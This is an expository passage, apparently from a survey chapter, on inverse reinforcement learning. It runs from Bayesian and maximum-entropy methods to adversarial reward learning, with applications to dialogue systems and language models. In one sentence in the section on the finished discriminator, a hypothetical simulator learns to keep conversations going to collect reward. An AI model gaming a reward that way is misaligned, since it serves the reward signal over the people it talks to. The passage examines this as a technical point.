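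The usual alternative is to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, but not always. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this model for the actions of an expert:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b;R)}}$$

$Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. The number $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one with probability 50% at $\alpha = 0$, 73% at $\alpha = 1$ and over 99% at $\alpha = 5$.

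Bayes' rule then turns a log into a probability for every candidate reward. The researcher starts with a prior, $P(R)$, which says how plausible each reward is before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions:

$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(R) \prod_{i} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Suppose the company thinks a solved problem is worth either 5 or 20 follow-ups to a certain customer, with equal probability. The customer meets a technical fault, which a follow-up solves one time in ten, and leaves. At $\alpha = 1$, a customer with the lower value would leave 63% of the time, and one with the higher value only 1.5%. This departure therefore raises the probability of the lower value from 50% to 98%. But if the company assumes customers choose much less reliably, at $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability rises only to 56%. The strength of the conclusion depends largely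 on $\alpha$, which the researcher usually has to assume.

Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator of the choice formula as a constant when they write out the final distribution. The denominator changes with $R$, so an implementation should keep it. Without it, adding the same positive amount to every state's reward would raise the log's computed probability, even though it would not change anyone's choices.

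The prior can supply knowledge that the log lacks. A prior concentrated near zero suits tasks in which few states matter, while one with peaks at both extremes suits tasks with a clear goal. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that relates the rewards of neighbouring states, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. They also proved that the margin method is a special case of theirs. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the linear program returns the most probable reward under a particular prior that favours zeros. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended this result to most of the earlier algorithms.

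The most probable reward can be a poor summary when several different rewards fit well. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average reward over the whole distribution, because it has the smallest expected squared error. The policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the highest expected value under that distribution, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward.

That average is hard to compute, so the PolicyWalk algorithm estimates it by taking a random walk through possible rewards. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward, checks whether the current policy is still optimal, repairs the policy if not, and accepts or rejects the change according to how probable the new reward is. After enough steps, the rewards visited approximate the distribution. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk came closer to the true reward than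 the linear program did when the demonstrators were imperfect learners or looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged that Bayesian IRL was hard to scale and had worked only in fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has since introduced a method that needs much less computation for each sampling step and extends the approach to continuous states. The approach is still far from being able to handle logs of free-form conversations.

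### Maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) returned to matching feature expectations, this time by assigning a probability to each whole session $\zeta$, with features $f_\zeta$. With three kinds of session, only one set of proportions gives the averages (0.9, 0.3), but a real log has thousands of kinds, and countless sets of proportions would give the right averages. They chose the set with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so that the probabilities differ between sessions only as much as the averages require.

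The calculation is short. Maximise $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta)$, on the condition that the average features equal the recorded average $\tilde{f}$ and that the probabilities add up to one. Attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the first condition and $c$ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

$$-\ln P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta^{\top} f_\zeta + c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^{\top} f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

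where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all sessions. The multipliers $\theta$ act as reward weights. Sessions with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a session about 2.7 times as likely.

The same weights make the recorded sessions as probable as possible. The average log probability of the record is

$$L(\theta) = \theta^{\top}\tilde{f} - \ln Z(\theta)$$

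and the derivative of $\ln Z(\theta)$ is $\sum_\zeta e^{\theta^{\top}f_\zeta} f_\zeta / Z(\theta)$, which is just the model's own average of the features. Therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

or observed features minus expected features. If people in the log ask fewer follow-ups than the model predicts, the weight on follow-ups goes down. When the gradient reaches zero, the averages match, and the guarantee from Abbeel and Ng applies.

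For the 100 sessions, both weights start at zero. The model then gives each kind of session a probability of one third, so the expected features are (0.667, 0.333). The first gradient is (0.9, 0.3) − (0.667, 0.333) = (0.233, −0.033). The second component is small because the untrained model happens to predict almost the right number of follow-ups. But raising the weight on solutions makes all solved sessions more likely, including those with a follow-up. The model then predicts too many follow-ups, so their weight has to fall much further.

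The final weights follow from the proportions. Sessions solved at once are six times as common as abandoned ones, so $e^{\theta_1} = 6$ and a solution has a weight of $\ln 6 = 1.79$. Sessions with a follow-up are half as common as those solved at once, so a follow-up has a weight of $-\ln 2 = -0.69$. In this model, a solution is worth about 2.6 follow-ups. The perfect fit is not evidence for the model, because two free weights can reproduce any three nonzero proportions.

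The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, so longer sessions have too many to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working through the states twice. A backward pass adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that can follow each action, which gives the probability of that action. A forward pass uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state, and from those the expected features. Their version approximates an unlimited horizon with a long fixed one. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an exact algorithm learned better rewards than the approximate ones and still scaled to a large set of driving data.

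The original paper also used driving data, from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh who covered over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 states, and the reward used 22 features such as road type and left turns. On 7,403 trips held out for testing, the route predicted by the paper's model overlapped with the actual one for 78.8% of the distance. The Boltzmann model, applied one action at a time, reached 77.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. Most of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning a reward, and less came from the choice between the two behaviour models.

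Ziebart and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds to modelling behaviour as a choice of one action at a time. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, a driver who is indifferent at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, but its results then depend on how a researcher counts the routes. If the company listed polite and curt follow-ups as separate kinds of session, the fitted weight on a follow-up would fall from −0.69 to −1.39, with no change in what any customer did.

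### When chance decides part of the outcome

So far, the 100 customers have chosen their outcomes. In reality, a customer chooses only whether to ask, and the assistant's answer determines whether the problem gets solved. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled such chance events with an approximation that multiplies the probability of each path by the probability of the random outcomes along it. They assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

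That assumption can fail badly. Suppose a customer can leave, for a reward of 0, or ask a follow-up, at no penalty, that works one time in ten. If a solution is worth 5, asking is worth 0.5 on average. The approximation averages the exponentials of the possible rewards, $0.1 \times e^5 + 0.9 \times e^0 \approx 15.7$, and predicts that the customer will ask 94% of the time, almost as if they could choose whether the follow-up works. Applying the exponential to the average reward gives a weight of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$ and a prediction of 62%. A researcher who saw customers ask 62% of the time and fitted the approximate model would therefore underestimate the value of a solution, at about 2 instead of 5.

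Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the problem by maximising causal entropy instead of ordinary entropy. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the person knew when taking it, so future states cannot influence earlier actions. Ordinary entropy also counts uncertainty about outcomes, and Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising it makes a model favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

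The solution works backward from the last step:

$$Q(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$
$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

The first line takes the ordinary average over chance outcomes. The second replaces the maximum an optimal decision-maker would take with a softened version that gives every action some probability. The choice rule looks Boltzmann-rational with $\alpha = 1$, except that it accounts for the person continuing to make imperfect choices later. The gradient is still the observed features minus the expected features. Gleave and Toyer show that the method reduces to the 2008 method when the outcomes of actions are not random.

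Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter hovering task. They made five flawed demonstrations by adding noise to the actions of a good controller. A margin method did poorly because no reward made those flights optimal. The controller trained on the causal model's reward did at least as well as the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer described the causal model as the most popular formulation of IRL in 2022. Many of its successors keep the gradient and replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

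### What the methods require

| Method | How people are assumed to choose | Computation | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, whole policy known | Optimally | One linear program | Transition model, penalty, limit on rewards |
| Matching feature expectations | Any way, if the aim is only to match performance | A best policy in every round | Features, transition model or simulator |
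| Bayesian | Boltzmann-rationally | Optimal values for each reward the walk tries | Prior, $\alpha$, transition model |
| Maximum causal entropy | Better actions exponentially more often | Softened values at every gradient step | Features, transition model |

The transition model is the hardest of these to supply for a conversation, because it has to predict how the other party will reply. Errors in the model cause errors in the inferred reward. If the researcher underestimates how often follow-ups work, customers who persist will seem to value a solution more than they do.

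The four methods in the table also rely on the researcher to choose the features that describe each state, and none of them checks that choice. Later methods let a neural network build the features, often by training a discriminator to tell human behaviour from a model's.

### Learning from scored sessions

The methods above also need behaviour that is at least roughly good. Many logs don't meet that standard, and for some decisions nobody can demonstrate the right choice. In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) give the example of a telephone system that must choose between a neutral, a calm and a dynamic tone of voice, when no expert can be sure which is best for a given caller. They proposed collecting dialogues of any quality and then asking experts to give each one an overall score, which an algorithm divides among the states or transitions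 of the dialogue.

One way to do this is ordinary regression. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total reward of dialogue $i$ is $\theta^{\top}\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the discounted sum of its features. The algorithm picks the weights whose totals come closest to the scores $v_i$:

$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(v_i - \theta^{\top}\mu_i\right)^2 = \left(\sum_{i} \mu_i \mu_i^{\top}\right)^{-1} \sum_{i} \mu_i v_i$$

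Suppose a rater gives 8 points to support sessions solved at once, 6 to those solved after a follow-up and 0 to abandoned ones. Regression then gives weights of 8 for a solution and −2 for a follow-up, so one solution offsets four follow-ups, compared with 2.6 when the company inferred the reward from behaviour. The number of sessions of each kind makes no difference, because the scores measure how good a session was and the regression doesn't have to model why it happened. The regression needs no transition model or inner loop. Reinforcement learning is used only afterwards, to find a policy for the finished reward.

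El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin also tried reward shaping, which estimates the value $V$ of each state from the scores and sets the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$, with the value of the starting state added once. Adding up these rewards over a dialogue cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the discounted value of the last state. The method therefore works only if how a dialogue ends is a good guide to its quality.

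El Asri and colleagues tested both algorithms on 740 calls to a system that booked technicians for people with landline faults. The callers, not experts, scored the calls from −1 to 1. After training on 540 calls, the algorithms predicted the scores of the other 200 with an average error of 0.29 for regression and 0.31 for shaping. They don't report the error from guessing the average score every time, so it is hard to tell how good these results are.

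The average errors fell to 0.07 and 0.03 when callers' ratings were replaced with a formula based on task completion, time-outs, recognition failures and length. The algorithms could therefore spread a score accurately when the system's records determined it, but callers were judging something those records left out. Some accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned and gave the call a low rating, while the system recorded a successful booking. Because these bookings ended in the same state as the planned ones, the reward was too high for them and too low for the planned ones.

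Similarly, both algorithms misjudged every call that ended in a hang-up until the researchers added a hang-up state. This fix works only if hanging up always means failure. El Asri and colleagues note that this may not be true of an airline's phone line, where some callers just want a price. The regression also could not determine from the scores which of two transitions deserved the credit, because one part of the call always led to the same next part. The researchers had to add a penalty on large weights to get a single answer.

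In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) analysed when scoring sessions is worth the effort, assuming that each score equals the session's true total reward plus random error. The squared error of the inferred reward is then roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of scored sessions, so four times as many sessions halve the typical error. The error bound is worse when features nearly always occur together.

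The researchers compared the scoring method with learning from unscored demonstrations on randomly generated decision processes with 100 states. The demonstrator acted optimally in some states and at random in the rest. With 300 trajectories, Abbeel and Ng's projection method matched the scoring method when the demonstrator was optimal in about 60% of states. With 500 trajectories, the demonstrator had to be optimal in about 80%. For a newer IRL method, which treats the problem as classification, the corresponding figures were about 40% and 55%. Scores therefore work better when the recorded behaviour is poor, and unscored behaviour has to be closer to optimal to match them as the log grows. The comparison somewhat favours scoring, because the researchers generated the scores from the true reward plus noise, exactly as the method assumes.

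For a more realistic test, they used a system that negotiates appointments. Users had rated 1,734 real dialogues from 1 to 10, and the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a rating from the number of turns, speech recognition problems and task completion. They used the formula to rate simulated dialogues in which the system acted at random. They then inferred a reward from the rated dialogues and trained a policy on it. They compared this policy with a handwritten one that always repeated what it had heard and then accepted any slot that suited the system well enough.

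| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Recognition failures | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 scored dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,000 | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Learned from 1,500 | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

El Asri and colleagues present this as a better compromise between speed and success. The gain is 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, based on a formula that predicts users' ratings, since no real users tried the new policy. Task completion in this simulation measures how well the chosen slot suits the user and, at half weight, the system. The learned policy therefore saves nearly two turns by booking worse appointments. Whether users would accept that trade depends on whether the formula accurately predicts how much they dislike long calls.

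## Learning a reward by telling human behaviour from machine behaviour

In a log of free-form conversations, almost no state occurs twice, and there are far too many possible texts to work through them all, as maximum-entropy IRL would require. The features that matter in these conversations are also hard to list.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoids both problems by training a discriminator, a classifier that tells recorded human behaviour from a model's. The model earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as human. Because the discriminator can be a neural network that builds its own features, this works on inputs far too complicated for the earlier methods. But the reward now measures how closely the model's behaviour resembles the recorded behaviour, which has many distinctive properties that people don't care about.

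### The adversarial loop

Suppose the support company wants to train a user simulator on its log of customers. The procedure is:

1. Let the current simulator hold some conversations with a copy of the assistant.
2. Train the discriminator for a few steps on these conversations and the recorded ones. For each state and action, it outputs $D(s,a)$, its estimate of the probability that a customer produced them.
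3. Turn that output into a reward, such as $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is high wherever the simulator passes for a customer.
4. Improve the simulator slightly on this reward by direct reinforcement learning.
5. Go back to step 1 with the improved simulator.

Ho and Ermon write this as a contest between the policy and the discriminator:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\right] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

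(They give the two sides the opposite labels, which doesn't change the method.) The first two terms measure how well the discriminator classifies. The discriminator is trained to raise them and the policy is trained to lower them. $H$ is the causal entropy from the previous section, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours varied behaviour. Generative adversarial networks use the same kind of contest to learn to produce realistic images that a classifier mistakes for real ones.

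Most of the saving in computation comes from step 4, which replaces the classical inner loop with a single small improvement. The method also doesn't need a table of transition probabilities, because it estimates both averages from samples.

Ho and Ermon justify the loop by proving that inferring a reward and then finding the best policy for it amounts to looking for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the human one. A policy's occupancy measure, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected discounted number of times the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. With no restriction on the reward, the match is exact. The reward of each state-action pair is then a multiplier, like the weights $\theta$ in the maximum-entropy derivation, for the condition that the policy use that pair as often as the person did.

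Matching a finite log exactly would be a mistake, because the policy could never do anything the log doesn't contain. The discriminator provides a less strict measure. When the discriminator is optimal, the first two terms of the formula equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from policies they had trained on the true reward. The method nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with very few demonstrations. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm.

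The method learns from few demonstrations, but it needed about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the expert on the true reward. A physics simulator can easily provide that much interaction, but in dialogue a program usually has to play the other speaker.

### Why the finished discriminator is no use as a reward

For any given policy, the best possible discriminator is

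$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)}{\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)+\rho_{\pi}(s,a)}$$

Suppose customers whose problem is still open ask a follow-up 60% of the time and leave 40% of the time, while the untrained simulator asks 90% of the time and leaves 10%. If both reach this state equally often, $D^*$ is $0.6/1.5 = 0.4$ for asking and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ for leaving. The rewards are 0.51 for asking and 1.61 for leaving, so the simulator learns to leave more often. Once it also asks 60% of the time, $D^*$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for both actions.

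Now that the simulator is accurate, the discriminator gives every action the same reward, 0.69. Its rewards were useful only while the simulator was wrong. A company that used this discriminator to train a new simulator would learn nothing about customers. The new simulator might even learn to keep conversations going as long as possible, because each extra action adds another 0.69 to its total reward.

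Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the contest but give the discriminator a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

The policy's own probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ is known, so only $f$ has to be learned. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. At the end of training $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but that now requires $e^{f}$ to equal the human probability of each action. In the example, $f$ is $\ln 0.6 = -0.51$ for asking and $\ln 0.4 = -0.92$ for leaving, so $f$ still reflects the preference for asking even though $D$ is the same for both actions.

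This is still not quite what the company wants, because at convergence $f$ is the action's advantage, which depends on the environment. The advantage is how much the action's value exceeds the state's overall value. An $f$ learned from customers who gave up on technical faults would still favour leaving after the company had improved the assistant, as a clone would.

Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two learned parts:

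$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms in $h$ have the same form as the shaping rewards that El Asri and colleagues used, and they cancel in the same way, so they don't affect which policy is best. Ideally, $h$ captures how promising each state is in the current environment, leaving $g$ to represent what the person wants. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

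Conversations don't satisfy these conditions very well. An assistant's answers vary, so the environment is random from the customer's side. If a customer dislikes typing follow-ups, the reward also depends on the action. The guarantee can therefore motivate using the method in dialogue, but it doesn't establish that the resulting $g$ is correct.

In experiments on random decision processes with 16 states, the version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, but the version whose reward also depended on the action did not. After the transition probabilities changed, the second version produced policies only slightly better than random. In another test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after it had learned to run. A policy trained afresh on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with −59 for the policy that Ho and Ermon's method had learned on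 the healthy ant and 316 for training on the true reward.

When nothing changed between training and testing, the two adversarial methods performed about equally well. The state-only restriction could hurt performance in this setting. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, it cut the score from 1,840 to 892.

### Booking hotels and trains

Researchers applied these methods to dialogue within a couple of years. In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) trained a system to help users with tasks such as finding a hotel, reserving a restaurant and choosing a train, often in the same conversation. They used MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 human-to-human conversations across seven domains. The system was the agent, and each action was a set of dialogue acts, such as offering a restaurant and asking about the price.

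They kept the division of $f$ into $g$ and $h$, although they let $g$ depend on the action. They dropped the classifier form and adjusted $f$ directly, so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[f(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[f(s,a)\right]$$

If $f$ were a weighted sum of features, the gradient would be the observed features minus the policy's, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The system received a reward of $f - \log\pi$ after every turn.

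Three of the comparison systems used a handwritten reward of 80 for a successful conversation, −40 for a failed one and −1 for each turn. A fourth, ALDM, learned its reward with a discriminator but received it only at the end of each conversation. All of them trained with a rule-based user simulator. A conversation counted as a success if the system gave all the requested information and every booking met the user's requirements.

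| System | Reward | Turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-MBCM | Handwritten | 3.0 | 28.9% |
| ACER | Handwritten | 10.5 | 50.8% |
| PPO | Handwritten | 9.8 | 59.1% |
| ALDM | Learned, given at the end | 12.5 | 61.2% |
| Guided Dialog Policy Learning | Learned, given every turn | 7.6 | 86.5% |
| People in the collection | None | 7.4 | 75.0% |

The comparison with PPO is the most informative because the two systems differ only in their reward. The learned reward raised success by 27 points. A variant that gave the learned reward only at the end of the conversation reached 76.4%, so about ten of those points came from giving it earlier. Because GP-MBCM was penalised for each turn, it learned to finish in three turns, usually without completing the task.

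The learned reward also tracked success reasonably well. Its total averaged 11 in the 865 successful conversations and −72 in the 135 failed ones. This difference is better evidence of the reward's quality than the success rate, because a policy trained on a mediocre reward can still succeed often.

The human operators' bookings met the users' requirements more often than the system's, with a match rate of 95% against 84%, so it would be wrong to conclude that the system was better than people. The human conversations fell short mainly on requested information, possibly because the volunteers playing the users forgot to ask for some of it.

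The bigger problem is that the new system's large advantage appeared with only one artificial user, a rule-based simulator. When Takanobu and colleagues replaced it with a neural network trained on the collection, the system's success rate fell to 19.7%, compared with 18.6% for ACER and 18.3% for PPO. They blame the neural simulator, which often gave unreasonable replies, and they are probably right. Crowd workers who read pairs of transcripts judged the new system more successful than PPO in 59 pairs and less successful in 10, with 31 draws. But those transcripts also came from the rule-based simulator, and no person in the study used the system to try to make a booking.

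### Imitating film dialogue

Open conversation has no bookings to check, so there is more reason to learn a reward, but the result is harder to evaluate. In *Dialogue Generation*, Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) trained a system to write the next line of a conversation, using about 157,000 short exchanges from film scripts. Systems trained only to predict the next line tended to produce safe replies such as "I don't know".

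They compared two adversarial methods. DG-AIL follows Ho and Ermon, with a discriminator that evaluates the whole exchange. DG-AIRL has a reward model that scores every word, given the two preceding lines and the words so far. To fit it, they maximised the probability of the real lines under the maximum-entropy model. That requires the sum $Z$ over all possible lines. They estimated $Z$ from lines the system had written, weighting each by $e^{r}/q$, where $r$ is its reward and $q$ is the probability that the system would write it. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the system writing some lines much more often than others.

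Annotators compared pairs of replies to the same context. They preferred DG-AIRL to an ordinary next-line predictor in 44% of pairs and the predictor in 27%. They preferred DG-AIRL to DG-AIL in 36% of pairs and DG-AIL in 27%, with the rest tied. Other annotators rated single replies as 0 (unusable), 1 (usable but generic) or 2 (good). DG-AIRL averaged 0.54, DG-AIL 0.53 and the predictor 0.40.

An older adversarial system, SeqGan, scored 0.39. DG-AIL has the same design plus an entropy term, which discourages the system from giving the same reply to everything. On these ratings, nearly all the improvement came from the entropy term, and the word-by-word reward added almost nothing. The direct comparisons are slightly more favourable to the word-by-word reward. Agreement between annotators was low, at 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the annotators rated 59% of DG-AIRL's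 replies unusable.

Screenwriters write film dialogue to entertain an audience, so even a perfect reward learned from it would measure how much a line sounds like film dialogue. This is quite different from what people want from someone they are talking to.

### Language models trained on example answers

Developers usually begin adapting a language model with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers. This is the same method as behavioural cloning. Several groups have asked whether they could also learn a reward from the same examples.

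Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that one kind of IRL differs from fine-tuning by a single extra term. For each token $a$ in the examples, following text $s$ and leading to text $s'$, their method minimises

$$\lambda\big(v(s) + \log\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2 - \log\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $v$ is the estimated value of a piece of text. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning, and setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves only that. The expression in the large brackets is, up to scale, the reward that the model implicitly assigns to the token, so the reward comes as a by-product. This version needs no discriminator and no text from the model itself, which makes it cheap. On models of up to three billion parameters, Wulfmeier and colleagues found small gains in performance, clearest in mathematics, and more varied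 answers.

*Inverse-RLignment*, published by Sun and van der Schaar in the same year, used a discriminator but trained it only once. According to a later summary by Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, the discriminator learned to tell a fine-tuned model's answers from those of the same model before fine-tuning, and was then used to pick the best of several new answers. Comparing two versions of one model reduces the risk that the discriminator relies on punctuation or favourite phrases. Such features are often enough to tell the original examples from a model's answers, but they make a poor basis for a reward.

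*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) returned to the full adversarial loop to teach models to reason. Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its final answers, but many tasks have no such check. The paper's method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic also reasons, then decides which of two answers came from the expert.

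Cai and colleagues found training unstable when the critic judged one answer at a time, as in Ho and Ermon's method. As the policy improves, the critic finds it harder to tell its answers from the expert's and eventually guesses, so the policy's reward becomes noise. RARO shows the critic the expert's answer and the policy's side by side and allows it to declare a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and a smaller reward for a tie. If the tie reward is 0.55, the critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The policy also receives a fixed reward for a tie, so when its answers are as good as the expert's, its reward is steady instead of depending on the critic's guess.

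| Task and model size | Best method without a checker | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

In poetry, where no checker exists, GPT-5 chose RARO's poem over the human expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues then tested a smaller model on mathematics, removing parts of the method one at a time. The full version scored 41.3%. It scored 38.6% without ties and 36.9% without paired answers. Without a store of old answers to keep the critic from forgetting, it scored 35.4%, about the same as supervised fine-tuning.

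These results are strong, and the mathematical ones are easy to explain. In mathematics, the most reliable difference between an expert's answer and a poor one is that the expert's is correct, so resemblance to the expert is an unusually good substitute for correctness. In a support chat, a fluent answer in the expert's style may still contain the wrong refund policy. RARO's reward is also a large language model's judgement, with no weights that a person could read. Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable critic as future work.

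### A reward with eight features

PARED, the method that Wiliński and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps the adversarial loop but restricts the discriminator to a few properties with names. For each answer it computes eight features: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from another language model; the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048; and the proportions of five topics, which an algorithm finds by looking for words that tend to occur together. The discriminator is a logistic regression:

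$$D(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}P_2(z) + b)}}, \qquad r = \log D(z)$$

where $z$ is the list of features and $P_2(z)$ contains the features, their squares and the products of every pair. That makes 44 weights and a constant, few enough for a person to read.

Wiliński and colleagues show that, under this restriction, the discriminator does no better than chance exactly when the demonstrations and the model's answers have the same average for each of the 44 quantities. PARED is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature expectations, with a discriminator used to set the weights. Anything the features don't measure, such as whether a date is right, can affect the reward only through the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

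The demonstrations were answers to 2,000 prompts from a public collection, with each prompt answered once for an adult and once for a child. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote all of them, following instructions about each audience. Gemma 3, another language model, supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results. The experiments therefore test whether PARED can recover some of what distinguishes GPT-5.1's answers and whether another model rates the results highly, but not whether PARED recovers what adults or children want. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations aren't human data and that the judge may favour certain styles or lengths.

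**Choosing among answers.** The first experiment used the reward to choose among a model's answers, without training the model on it. A separate discriminator for each audience learned to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model. Given a new answer from each model, the discriminator scored GPT-5.1's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. For each of 400 new prompts per audience, it then picked the answer it scored highest out of 16 from GPT-OSS-20B, and the judge compared that answer with another of the 16 chosen at random.

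The chosen answer won 383 times, lost 275 and tied 142, a win rate of 58.2% excluding ties. The rate was 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, though the 95% interval for adults includes 50%. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

Another explanation is that the discriminator had partly learned to recognise GPT-5.1. In a control experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the audience instructions and one without. The discriminator then ranked the right answer higher only 68% of the time, compared with 88% when the two sets came from different models. Much of its apparent skill may have come from differences between the two models, which don't help in choosing among answers from the same model.

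**Training a model.** In the main experiment, the researchers used the reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning, while the discriminator kept adapting to the model's latest answers. Training started from either the released version or one the researchers had first fine-tuned on the 4,000 demonstrations. The judge compared each trained model with the released version.

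| Method | From the released model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% |

(Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward, here treating GPT-5.1's answer as the better one.)

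The rise from 79.0% to 85.8% is the best evidence for PARED. It learned its reward from the same demonstrations already used to fine-tune the model, so the demonstrations must have contained information that fine-tuning had not used. The 95% intervals for the two figures don't overlap, but the intervals for PARED and direct preference optimisation do.

When started from the released model, PARED did worse than fine-tuning. It also did no better than averaging the two scores, so the demonstrations seem to have added nothing in that case. Fine-tuning has the advantage of using every word of the demonstrations, whereas PARED uses only eight numbers for each. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning alone, which reached 57.9%. PARED reached 64.6% from the released model and 65.5% after fine-tuning.

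The result was weaker with another model, Gemma 3-4B. PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1% to 61.8%, but a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which ignores the demonstrations, raised it to 75.9%. In a third set-up, with new prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED beat fine-tuning from both starting points and did better when it started from the released model.

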